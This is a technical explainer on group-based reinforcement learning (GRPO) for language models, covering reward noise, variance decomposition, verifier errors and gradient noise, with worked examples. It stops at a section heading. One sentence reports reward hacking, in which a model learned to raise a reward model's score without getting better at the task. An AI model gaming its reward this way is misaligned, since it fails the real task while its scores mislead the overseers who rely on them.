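# Reward noise and batch reward variance in group-based reinforcement learning for language models

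## How a group of scored responses becomes a policy update

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, something scores them, and a training rule adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In the group-based version, the model answers each prompt several times, and the rule makes an answer more likely if it scored above its group's average and less likely if it scored below. Developers use this kind of training mostly to improve reasoning in mathematics and programming, where a program can often check the result.

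*Reward noise* is the difference between the reward a response received and the reward an error-free scorer would have given it. For example, a checker may mark a correct answer wrong because of its formatting. Scores also vary for reasons other than error. One batch of prompts may contain more hard problems than the last, and eight answers are a small sample of what a model might write. All of these contribute to the *batch reward variance*, the variance of all the rewards used in one update. Much of the difficulty is in working out which part of this variance matters.

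The most common group-based method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang et al., 2024) introduced it with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Training with GRPO raised the model's accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. The company DeepSeek later used GRPO for its reasoning model R1, and Wolfe's *GRPO++* describes it as the method behind most open-source reasoning models.

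Each update starts with B prompts. The model samples G complete responses to each prompt, which form a *group*, and the B groups form the *batch*. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports sampling 16 responses to each of 32 prompts, or 512 responses per update. Olmo 3, an open model, was also trained with 512 responses per update, with 8 responses to each of 64 prompts.

### Where the rewards come from

For mathematics and code, the scorer is usually a *verifier*, which marks a response right (1) or wrong (0). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) sorts verifiers by what they compare a response with. Answer checkers extract the final answer and test whether it is equivalent to a reference. Execution-based checkers run the response, for instance a program against unit tests. Model-based verifiers are language models that judge a response against a reference. Simple rules can also check constraints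 on form. DeepSeek added an equally weighted format reward to its accuracy reward to make the model put its reasoning and answer inside the right tags.

When no rule can judge a response, a *reward model* can supply the score. A reward model is a neural network trained on examples to predict how good a response is, and it returns a graded number rather than just right or wrong. The original work on GRPO used one, which Shao and colleagues trained from their own base model. DeepSeek later built one for helpfulness from 66,000 pairs of responses and another for safety from 106,000 labelled responses. It did not use such models for reasoning tasks, because its engineers had seen the language model learn to raise the score without getting better at the task, which is called reward hacking.

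A third source is a general-purpose language model acting as judge, often with a rubric. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on models that write research reports, the judge scores each criterion from 0 to 1. The weighted average of those scores makes up half the reward, and format, citation quality and tool use make up the rest.

GRPO does not check whether a reward is correct, so it uses wrong scores in the update the same way it uses correct ones. Shao and colleagues raised this problem in the paper that introduced GRPO, noting that even a carefully annotated dataset of reasoning steps contained about 20% wrong labels.

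### From rewards to advantages

Write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes $y$ more likely. Weight that direction by the reward $r$, average over responses, and the result is the direction that raises the expected reward. The same holds after subtracting a *baseline* $b$ from the reward:

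$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The baseline may be any number that does not depend on the response. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, explain that subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged because probabilities sum to one, so the log-probability gradients, and any constant multiple of them, average to zero. A good baseline reduces the variance of the updates. Suppose the model always solves a certain prompt. With no baseline, every sampled response gets a reward of 1, and the update pushes up the probability of each one. These sizeable changes cancel out only over many batches.

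GRPO's predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a *value function*, a second network that learns to predict the reward still to come at each token (a word or word fragment). Shao and colleagues dropped this network partly because it is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it takes more memory and computation. They also argued that it is hard to train well, because the scorer usually rewards only the last token while the value function has to be accurate at every one. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), PPO needs weights for the current model, a reference copy and the value function, while GRPO needs only the first two.

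GRPO replaces the learned prediction with the group's average reward. This requires more sampling, because GRPO needs at least two responses per prompt to make a comparison, whereas PPO typically uses one. The group mean includes the response being judged, so it is not quite independent of that response, but this is harmless. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that for a group of $G$ responses, subtracting the group mean gives exactly $(G-1)/G$ times the result of subtracting the mean of the other responses. With eight responses that factor is 7/8, which the learning rate absorbs.

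GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation. The *advantage* of response $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},\qquad \bar r=\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j,\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\bar r)^2}.$$

With right-or-wrong rewards, the formula depends only on $k$, the number of correct responses in the group of $G$. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, a correct response gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$, and a wrong one gets $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gives the same expressions in terms of the *success rate* $p$, the probability that the model answers the prompt correctly, and points out that GRPO reinforces a success more strongly than it discourages a failure on prompts the model usually fails, and does the reverse on prompts it usually solves. Dividing by the standard deviation is the contested step, and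 a popular variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves it out.

### From advantages to new parameters

Every token in a response receives that response's advantage. A decisive step in a proof and a filler phrase in front of it get the same push, because the scorer saw only the outcome. If the model has not changed since it wrote the responses, one group contributes the gradient

$$g=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t}),$$

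where $|y_i|$ is the length of response $i$ in tokens and $y_{i,t}$ is its $t$-th token. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), the paper behind Dr. GRPO, objects to the division by length as well, on the ground that it biases training towards longer responses.

Often the model *has* changed. Sampling is slow, so DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 portions, with one update for each. By the last portion the model had taken fifteen steps since it wrote the responses. GRPO corrects for this with a probability ratio, inherited from PPO, and it limits how far that ratio can carry the update. Let $w_{i,t}$ be the current probability of a token divided by its probability at sampling time. GRPO maximises

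$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\!\big(w_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(w_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.2$ and a positive advantage, the objective goes flat once the token's probability has risen to 1.2 times its old value, and the token stops contributing. If the advantage is negative, the same happens once the probability has fallen to 0.8 times its old value. A token whose probability has moved in the wrong direction still gets its full correction. When a trainer makes a single update after each round of sampling, as Shao and colleagues did, the ratio of new to old probability is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect.

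Settings for $\varepsilon$ vary considerably. DeepSeek used 10 for the first stage of R1, which makes the lower limit negative, so it can never bind. The company reported that a low value cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while a high value could make training unstable.

The last term, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Shao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.04, and DeepSeek set it to 0.001. Wolfe notes that people training reasoning models often omit the term because they want the model to move far from its starting point.

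Finally, the trainer averages the gradients of all the groups, often caps the length of the result, and passes it to an optimizer, commonly a version of Adam, which sets each parameter's step from running averages of past gradients. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) gives a typical small configuration: eight responses per prompt, 64 responses per step, clipping at 0.2 below and 0.28 above, a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ and a cap of 0.5 on gradient length. The model then samples responses to the next batch of prompts, and the cycle repeats.

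### A batch of four prompts

Suppose a batch has four prompts with eight responses each, and the verifier marks 8, 4, 1 and 0 responses correct for the four prompts, respectively.

| Prompt | Correct | Mean | Standard deviation | Variance | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.331 | 0.109 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
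| 4 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

For the third prompt, the lone success lies 0.875 above the mean, and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.331 gives 2.65. Some software computes the standard deviation with $G-1$ in place of $G$, as *SPPO* (2026) does in its derivation. This changes the 2.65 to 2.47 and the 1 in the second group to 0.94.

The second prompt has more weight in the update than the third. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, says that nearly decided prompts get systematically larger advantages than evenly split ones. That is true of the third group's lone success, but the average size of an advantage is 0.66 in that group and 1 in the second. Bay and Yearick's main result is that, for right-or-wrong rewards, a group's gradient equals its standard deviation times the difference between the average log-probability gradient of the correct responses and that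 of the wrong ones. The second prompt therefore enters the update with a coefficient of 0.5 and the third with 0.331. Without the division by the standard deviation, the coefficients would be 0.25 and 0.109, so the division narrows the relative gap between the two prompts but does not reverse it.

The figure of 2.65 also depends partly on chance. Suppose the model's true success rate on the third prompt is 1/8. When one response is correct, the other seven are all wrong only 39% of the time. Exactly one of the seven is also correct equally often, and each correct response then gets an advantage of 1.73. Over all possible groups, a correct response to this prompt gets an average advantage of about 1.98. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MaPP*, call this variation between groups composition noise, and it occurs even when the scorer makes no mistakes. They froze a model partway through training,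 drew 50 groups of eight for each of 100 prompts, and found that equally correct responses to the same prompt received widely different advantages depending on the other responses in the group.

The rewards for the first and last prompts contribute nothing to the update. When all the rewards in a group are equal, each one equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The formula then gives 0/0, so *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the usual practice of setting the advantage to zero. Other implementations add a small constant to the denominator, and *BV-Blend* (2026) includes a one-line proof that this also gives exactly zero. Any penalty for drifting from the reference model still applies to such a group.

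Groups with identical rewards are common. A prompt with success rate $p$ produces such a group of $G$ responses with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. With eight responses, this is under 1% for $p=1/2$ but 34% for $p=1/8$, so a group with no successes is weak evidence that the model cannot solve the problem. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with solve rates from 64 attempts each by the model Llama-3.1-8B. At eight responses per prompt, 44% of the groups would carry no signal. At 64, the share falls to 17%, and 11% of the problems would give no signal at any group size because the model solved them either every time or never. These figures are for one fixed model on an unfiltered collection, and a trainer who removes the easiest and hardest problems beforehand will start with a lower share. But the share tends to rise during training as the model masters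 more of its prompts. The DAPO method samples extra prompts and discards the groups with identical rewards, so it generates responses that it never uses.

### Two parts of the batch reward variance

Across the whole example batch, 13 of 32 responses are correct. The batch mean is 0.406 and the batch reward variance is $0.406\times0.594=0.241$. The law of total variance splits that number exactly in two. With $\bar r_x$ and $s_x^2$ for the mean and variance of the group for prompt $x$, and $\bar r$ now for the mean of the whole batch,

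$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{BG}\sum_{x}\sum_{i}(r_{x,i}-\bar r)^2}_{\text{batch reward variance: }0.241}\;=\;\underbrace{\frac1B\sum_x s_x^2}_{\text{within groups: }0.090}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac1B\sum_x(\bar r_x-\bar r)^2}_{\text{between prompts: }0.151}.$$

The *within-group* part is the average of the four variances in the table (0, 0.25, 0.109 and 0). It measures how much rewards vary among responses to the same prompt. The *between-prompt* part is the variance of the four group means. It measures how much the prompts differ in difficulty for this model, and here it makes up 63% of the total variance.

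Subtracting the group mean removes the between-prompt part of the reward variance. Every group then averages zero, and the variance of the centred rewards over the batch is 0.090, which is the within-group part. If the trainer had subtracted the batch mean of 0.406 instead, all eight responses to the first prompt would have had a weight of +0.594, and all eight to the last prompt a weight of −0.406. Those weights don't distinguish between responses to the same prompt. They add noise to the update but barely change its expected direction, since a baseline shared by the whole batch has almost no effect on the average.

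In *Amortized Molecular Optimization via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, bin Javaid, Hussain and colleagues (2026) trained a model to extend given molecular fragments into drug candidates, a task in which some fragments are far easier to build on than others. They centred rewards on the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. On their hardest objective, which combined four properties, this scored 0.619, compared with 0.475 for a baseline shared by all fragments and 0.552 for a learned value function. Group centring was also much more consistent, with a standard deviation in the score of 0.004 over three splits of the data, compared with 0.120 for the shared baseline. Three splits are few and the model generates molecules rather than text, but the mechanism is the same as in the four-prompt batch.

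The batch reward variance alone is therefore a poor guide to how much a model can learn from a batch. Suppose a batch has four prompts with eight responses each, and all the responses to two prompts are correct while all the responses to the other two are wrong. The variance is 0.25, the highest possible value for right-or-wrong rewards, but the rewards produce no gradient. The variance is also 0.25 if each prompt has four correct responses, but then every response contributes to the gradient. Replacing the unsolved prompt in the example batch with another that the model always solves lowers the batch reward variance from 0.241 to 0.226 without changing the gradient from the rewards.

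## Measuring how much of the reward variance is noise

Suppose the mean reward falls from 0.41 in one batch to 0.33 in the next. The second batch may contain harder prompts. The model may have written worse responses than it usually does for such prompts. The scorer may have made more mistakes. Or the update between the batches may have worsened the *policy*, the model's probabilities of giving each response. A trainer would react differently to each of these causes, but can't tell them apart from the logged mean alone.

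### Telling the causes apart

Each measurement below holds some of the causes fixed so that the others show.

| Measurement | What stays the same | What a difference reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Score the same responses twice | Prompts, responses, policy | Random scoring error |
| Compare scores with careful labels | Prompts, responses, policy | False positives and false negatives |
| Run one model twice on a fixed prompt set | Prompts, policy | Chance in which responses the model wrote |
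| Run two checkpoints on a fixed prompt set | Prompts | Change in the policy, if it exceeds that chance variation |
| Compare the gradients of two halves of a batch | Policy | Effect of all chance variation on the update |

Scoring twice matters most for a judge model, because its verdict can change from one call to the next. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the variance of the random error is half the average squared difference between the scores. For right-or-wrong scores, this equals half the share of responses on which the two verdicts differ. A judge whose verdicts differ on 6% of responses adds 0.03 to the reward variance. All of this falls in the within-group part, which was 0.090 in the four-prompt batch, so a third of the within-group variance would be unrelated to response quality.

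A program that checks answers usually gives the same response the same score every time, so scoring a response twice doesn't reveal the program's errors. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports such an error in TB-Lite, a benchmark of 100 tasks for models that operate a computer terminal. One task lacked its input data, and its tests gave full credit for an empty report, so the paper excluded the task from its evaluation. Finding such errors requires an audit, in which a person or a much stronger checker labels a sample of responses and the trainer compares the labels with the scores.

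The false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts. Auditing only accepted responses instead measures the share of those responses that are wrong, which depends on how often the model succeeds. With a false-positive rate of 5% and no false negatives, 31% of accepted responses are wrong if the model succeeds 10% of the time, compared with 5% if it succeeds 50% of the time.

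Audits also need to be fairly large. If 10 of 200 wrong responses pass, the 95% interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 3% to 9%. Errors also cluster in particular tasks, which small samples can miss. If one of 100 equally common tasks has a broken test, a random sample of 50 responses will miss that task about 60% of the time. Measured error rates go out of date because training pushes the policy towards whatever the scorer accepts. Methods that correct the rewards for scoring errors, such as *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), depend on accurate noise estimates.

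### How far the batch mean moves by chance

Even with a perfect scorer and an unchanging policy, the mean reward differs from batch to batch. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the success rate across prompts, and $\sigma^2$ the average variance of the rewards among responses to one prompt. A group's mean differs from the overall mean because its prompt is easier or harder than most, which contributes $\tau^2$, and because the model wrote only $G$ responses to it, which contributes $\sigma^2/G$. The batch mean averages $B$ independent groups, so

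$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar r)=\frac{\tau^2}{B}+\frac{\sigma^2}{BG}.$$

If the four-prompt batch's between-prompt variance of 0.151 and within-group variance of 0.090 are the true values, then with $G=8$ responses per prompt, the *standard error* of the batch mean (the square root of its variance) is about 0.036 for 128 prompts and 0.10 for 16. The choice of prompts accounts for 93% of the batch mean's variance, so sampling more responses per prompt barely reduces the standard error. Sixteen prompts with 64 responses each use as many responses as 128 prompts with 8 each, but the standard error is 0.098 instead of 0.036.

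A trainer can estimate the same standard error without the decomposition by dividing the standard deviation of the observed group means by $\sqrt B$, because those means already contain both kinds of variation.

A fixed prompt set removes the first term of the formula, which lowers the standard error for 128 prompts to 0.009. The difference between two independent batches has a standard error $\sqrt2$ times that of one batch, or 0.050 with 128 prompts. The fall from 0.41 to 0.33 is then 1.6 standard errors, and chance alone produces a change at least that large about 11% of the time. On a fixed set of 128 prompts, the same fall would be about six standard errors, and the policy or the scorer would almost certainly have changed.

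The standard error also gives a workable definition of an *outlier batch*. One reasonable rule flags a batch if its mean lies more than three standard errors from $m$, the average over recent batches:

$$|\bar r-m|>3\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{B}+\frac{\sigma^2}{BG}}.$$

With the variances above and a recent average of 0.41, the normal range is 0.30 to 0.51 for batches of 128 prompts and 0.10 to 0.71 for batches of 16. If the batch means follow a normal distribution, one batch in 370 will be flagged by chance, or about three in 1,000 updates. A flag therefore doesn't prove that anything went wrong, but it is a reason to rescore the responses and read some of them.

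The rule can detect smaller changes once the model has seen every prompt before. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) describes group-based methods as estimating a prompt's difficulty from several responses to it. A trainer can store those estimates and compare the batch mean with the mean for the same prompts on the last pass. With 128 prompts and eight responses to each prompt on each pass, the difference has a standard error of 0.013, so the threshold is 0.04 instead of 0.11. The policy will usually have improved since the last pass, so the comparison has to allow for the average gain over recent batches.

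All of this assumes that the prompts are drawn independently from one pool. Both variances change if the sampler favours prompts the model solves about half the time, or if a filter discards groups with identical rewards. In either case, the trainer should estimate the variances from batches that went through the same sampler and filter. If a statistic has no simple formula, such as the average within-group variance of a batch, the trainer can draw $B$ groups at random with replacement from recent batches, compute the statistic, and repeat this a few thousand times to see how much it varies.

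### Reward variance as a condition of learning

The model learns nothing from a group with identical rewards, so *SCOPE-RL* defines an effective gradient ratio, the share of prompts whose reward variance is above zero. This ratio is one half in the four-prompt batch. Two theorems relate the amount of variance to the speed of learning.

Leng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MMR1*, a paper on models that reason about images as well as text, give a minimum for the expected progress in one update. Let $J_x$ be the expected reward on prompt $x$, $\Delta J_x$ its change after one step, and $\eta$ the step size. Then

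$$\mathbb E[\Delta J_x]\ge\tfrac14\,c_{\min}\,\eta\,\mathrm{Var}(R).$$

The theorem assumes that the curvature of $J_x$ stays below some limit $L$ and that the squared length of the gradient is at least $c_{\min}\mathrm{Var}(R)$ for some positive constant $c_{\min}$. The proof expands $J_x$ around the current parameters. To first order, a step of size $\eta$ raises $J_x$ by $\eta$ times the squared length of the gradient, which is at least $\eta\,c_{\min}\mathrm{Var}(R)$ by the second assumption. Curvature reduces this gain by an amount that grows with $\eta^2$, so a small enough step keeps most of it. Leng and colleagues extend the result to GRPO, where clipping weakens the bound slightly.

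The bound depends mostly on the second assumption. Leng and colleagues treat it as a mild consequence of a positive definite Fisher information matrix, which means that every small change in the parameters changes the probabilities of some responses. But a change in the probabilities need not change the expected reward. At a local optimum, the gradient is zero even if the model fails half the time and the reward variance is 0.25. The bound applies only where changing the parameters can shift probability toward responses with higher reward.

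Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a limit in the other direction: with little variance, learning must be slow. The time until the expected reward on a prompt has risen by a given amount is at least of order

$$\Big(\text{average over prompts of }\mathrm{Var}(R)\Big)^{-1/3},$$

where the variance is that of the rewards under the starting policy. An eightfold cut in variance doubles this minimum time. The proof assumes that the model picks each token through a softmax, the standard function for turning a network's outputs into probabilities. It also assumes exact gradients and steps so small that training becomes a continuous flow. Low variance makes the gradient small, and Razin and colleagues show that it makes the higher derivatives small too, so the gradient cannot quickly recover. The theorem makes no promise about high variance.

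The experiments used the language model Pythia-2.8B and treated the scores of a strong reward model as the true reward. After one pass through the prompts, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the increase in the training reward and at 0.83 with the increase in the true reward. One scorer ranked every pair of responses correctly but gave them nearly equal rewards. Its reward variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for five less accurate reward models, and training with it increased the true reward much more slowly.

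Neither theorem distinguishes true differences between responses from scoring errors. Suppose a scorer gives each response 0 or 1 by tossing a coin. The reward variance is at its maximum of 0.25, but every policy has an expected reward of 0.5, so the gradient is zero and the second assumption of *MMR1* fails. A scorer that always makes the same mistakes can satisfy that assumption, but the theorem then guarantees progress on the wrong reward. Razin and colleagues saw something similar when they compared four public reward models. The model that had the highest variance for every starting policy produced the largest rise in its own reward, but it was inaccurate and did not produce the highest true reward.

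The same weakness affects methods that choose prompts by their variance. Leng and colleagues draw half of each batch with probabilities that favour prompts with varied reasoning and a high $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, where $\hat p$ is the measured success rate. A prompt the model never solves should have a measured variance of zero, but a 5% false-positive rate raises it to about 0.05, and 34% of the prompt's groups of eight then contain at least one response marked right. A prompt whose scorer marks responses right or wrong at random, with equal probability, gets the highest variance score.

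### Signal and noise in the gradient

The rewards affect the model only through the gradient, and a trainer can measure the noise there too. *SocialRL* (2026) defines the *gradient signal-to-noise ratio* as the squared length of the expected gradient divided by the sum of the gradient estimate's variances over all parameters. Multiplying every advantage by the same constant doesn't change the ratio, because it scales the numerator and denominator equally.

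For right-or-wrong rewards, Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, derive the ratio for a single group with $k$ correct responses out of $G$:

$$\mathrm{SNR}(k)=\frac{\|\mu_1-\mu_0\|^2}{S_1/k+S_0/(G-k)}.$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the expected log-probability gradients of correct and wrong responses, and $S_1$ and $S_0$ are their total variances. If the two variances are equal, the ratio is proportional to $k(G-k)/G$, which is $G$ times the within-group variance of the rewards. A group with four successes in eight has 2.3 times the ratio of a group with one. The paper concludes that the ratio rises with the number of successes, but with equal variances it rises only until half the responses are correct. Beyond that, there are fewer wrong responses, so the estimate of $\mu_0$ gets noisier. The group's standard deviation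 cancels out of the ratio, so dividing by it changes the group's weight in the batch but does not make its gradient more reliable.

For a whole batch, it is often easier to work with the *gradient noise scale*, the reciprocal of the ratio for a single response. Write $N=BG$ for the number of responses, $\mu$ for the expected gradient and $V/N$ for the total variance of the batch gradient. The noise scale is

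$$\nu=\frac{V}{\|\mu\|^2},$$

and it equals the number of responses at which signal and noise are equally strong. It does not show whether $\mu$ points in the right direction. For that, Wei and colleagues define the *alignment* $c$, the cosine of the angle between $\mu$ and the true gradient $g$. They then approximate the expected cosine between one batch's gradient $\hat g_N$ and the true gradient as

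$$\mathbb E[\cos(\hat g_N,g)]\approx\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/N}}.$$

The formula follows from two averages. The part of the batch gradient that lies along $g$ averages $c\|\mu\|$, and noise increases the typical length of the batch gradient to $\|\mu\|\sqrt{1+\nu/N}$. The cosine is $0.71c$ when the batch is as large as the noise scale and $0.10c$ when it is a hundredth of that size. A larger batch brings the cosine closer to $c$ but never above it. If $g$ is the gradient of the error-free reward, consistent scoring errors can lower $c$, and more sampling does not correct this. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Barke, 2026) divides the error of a gradient in a similar way, into a wrong length, a wrong direction and sampling variance. Only the sampling variance shrinks as the batch grows.

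A trainer can estimate $\nu$ without knowing $g$ by splitting a batch's prompts in half, keeping every group whole, and computing a gradient on each half. The noise in the two gradients is independent, so their cosine $h$ is roughly $1/(1+2\nu/N)$, and the cosine between the full batch's gradient and its own expectation is about $\sqrt{2h/(1+h)}$. If $h$ is 0.2, the full-batch cosine is about 0.58 and the noise scale $\nu$ is twice the batch size $N$. One split gives a noisy estimate, so it helps to average over several batches. A consistent scorer error affects both halves alike, so $h$ can be high even when both gradients point in a wrong direction.

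*Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) uses a different estimate, a ratio computed for each prompt from the gradients of individual responses with respect to the model's output scores instead of its parameters. This takes less compute, but the squared length of an average of $R$ noisy gradients includes $1/R$ of the noise. With eight responses, the ratio would be around 1/8 even if there were no signal.

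#### Measured noise scales

Wei and colleagues measured noise scale and alignment in two simulated control tasks. In Pendulum a controller swings a pole upright, and in HalfCheetah it makes a jointed figure run. The networks are small (5,772 parameters for HalfCheetah), so near-exact gradients are practical to compute. To estimate the true gradient, they sampled 8,192 attempts from each of 256 starting positions, about 2.1 million in all. The gradients from the two halves of this sample had a cosine similarity of at least 0.986, which implies a cosine similarity of at least 0.996 between the combined estimate and the true gradient.

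They then computed gradients from fresh batches of 16 to 65,536 attempts, in groups of 16, subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. They estimated $c$ and $\nu$ from the largest batches and used the formula to predict the cosine at six smaller sizes. The median error was 0.003 for HalfCheetah and 0.015 for Pendulum. The noise scale, in attempts, was:

| Task | 5 actions per attempt | 25 actions | 200 actions |
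|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 13 | 447 | 533 |
| HalfCheetah | 144 | 1,949 | 4,032 |

In HalfCheetah with 200 actions, the gradient estimated from a batch of 1,024 attempts would have an expected cosine of about 0.45 with the true gradient, and one estimated from 65,536 attempts about 0.97. Longer attempts are noisier partly because a single reward at the end is used for every action. Wei and colleagues prove that, for a reward between 0 and 1 and no baseline, the variance $V$ grows at most in proportion to the number of actions. The log-probability gradients of different actions are uncorrelated, so their variances add.

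The noise scale depends on the baseline and the size of the true gradient as well as on the rewards. For an untrained Pendulum policy with five actions, it was about 70,000 with no baseline and 10 with the group mean subtracted. It also rose sharply once Pendulum training levelled off, because the true gradient had become small. A rising noise scale late in training may therefore mean only that the model has little left to learn from its current prompts.

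Low noise doesn't guarantee that the gradient points in a good direction either. PPO's value function gave a lower noise scale than group centring in 66 of 90 comparisons on HalfCheetah, but its alignment was lower in every one. This would favour PPO in small batches and GRPO in large ones, and training runs on language models fit this. On mathematics problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points with batches of 4 and 16 responses. At 1,024 and 4,096 responses, GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO. Wei and colleagues did not report noise scales for the language models, but they compared gradients from different group sizes after compressing each response's gradient into 65,536 numbers. The split-half test could use the same compression.

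Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence for a larger language model in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, using GRPO with eight responses per prompt, and logged the length of the gradient for batches of 64 to 4,096 prompts. When noise dominates, the length should fall with the square root of the batch size, a slope of −0.5 on logarithmic axes. The measured slope was −0.468 between 64 and 1,024 prompts. Going from 2,048 to 4,096 prompts multiplied the length by 0.823, whereas pure noise would have multiplied it by 0.707.

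Putting that last ratio into the expression $\|\mu\|\sqrt{1+\nu/N}$ gives a noise scale of roughly 30,000 responses. That scale would produce a slope of −0.46 over the smaller batches, close to the measured slope. This is a rough estimate, because the run with the largest batches made only three or four updates in the period measured, and the runs had reached different policies by then. If it is about right, the gradient from 512 responses had a cosine of only 0.13 with the expected gradient. Many such updates can still add up to progress, because the noise tends to cancel while the expected direction persists, but only if the steps are small enough. Some methods therefore set the learning rate from the measured signal-to-noise ratio.

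## How noisy rewards distort the update

Scoring errors add noise to the gradient and can change its expected value. The damage depends on the kind of error and on the other rewards in the group. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a small error can produce as large an advantage as a real success.

### Random errors shrink the signal

Suppose a verifier errs at random. It accepts every wrong response with the same probability $\rho^+$, the false-positive rate, and rejects every right one with the same probability $\rho^-$, the false-negative rate. If $r^*$ is the error-free reward and $\tilde r$ the reward the verifier gives, then

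$$\mathbb E[\tilde r\mid r^*]=\rho^+ + J\,r^*,\qquad J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

A model with success rate $p$ gets an average reward of $\mu=\rho^+ + Jp$. Subtracting this baseline leaves $J(r^*-p)$ on average, which is $J$ times the error-free centred reward, so the expected gradient is also multiplied by $J$. With error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, $J=0.7$, so the expected gradient has 70% of its error-free length, however hard the prompt is.

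GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, and the errors change that too. *Noise-corrected GRPO* gives the variance of the observed rewards as $\mu(1-\mu)$, so in a large group the share of the signal that survives is

$$J\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{\mu(1-\mu)}}.$$

For a prompt with $p=0.1$, the errors raise the average reward to 0.17 and the standard deviation from 0.300 to 0.376, and GRPO keeps about 56% of the signal. The loss is greatest when $p$ is near 0 or 1. GRPO keeps 70% of the signal at $p=0.5$, but 47% at $p=0.9$ and only 23% at $p=0.01$. In groups of eight, it keeps about 65% at $p=0.1$. Small groups lose some signal to ties even with a perfect scorer, but here the errors reduce the share of tied groups from 43% to 23%.

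A higher learning rate can make up for a shorter gradient, but it also amplifies the noise. If noise dominates the gradient and is about equally strong for right and wrong responses, the signal-to-noise ratio at $p=0.1$ falls to $0.56^2$, or 31%, of its error-free value. The trainer would need about 3.2 times as many responses to restore it, with or without the division.

If $J$ is zero, right and wrong responses pass equally often and the expected gradient is zero. If $J$ is negative, training favours wrong responses. *Noise-corrected GRPO* proves that if $J$ is positive, the success rate stays above the reference model's but settles below the level that error-free rewards would give. The proof assumes that each update fully solves GRPO's objective, including the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The size of the shortfall depends on the strength of that penalty, $\beta$. For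 a prompt with an initial success rate of 10% and the error rates above, the paper's formula gives a final success rate of practically 100% at $\beta=0.04$, the value Shao and colleagues used. At $\beta=0.5$ it gives 65%, compared with practically 100% without errors.

Real errors are rarely spread so evenly. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures on eight responses to the same prompt, though shared difficulty may explain part of it. In the extreme case, the answer key is wrong and the checker rejects every correct response to that prompt. The prompt then loses its whole signal, while other prompts are unaffected.

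Judges that give graded scores add another kind of noise. If their errors average zero, the expected centred reward doesn't change, but an individual advantage can get the wrong sign. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma_\xi$. Subtracting the group mean leaves an error of standard deviation $\sigma_\xi\sqrt{1-1/G}$. A response whose true reward lies $\Delta$ above its group's mean therefore gets a positive advantage with probability

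$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma_\xi\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a group has eight responses and the errors are as large as the true differences. A response one standard deviation above the mean then gets the wrong sign 14% of the time, and a response half a standard deviation above it 30% of the time.

### Nearly tied groups magnify errors

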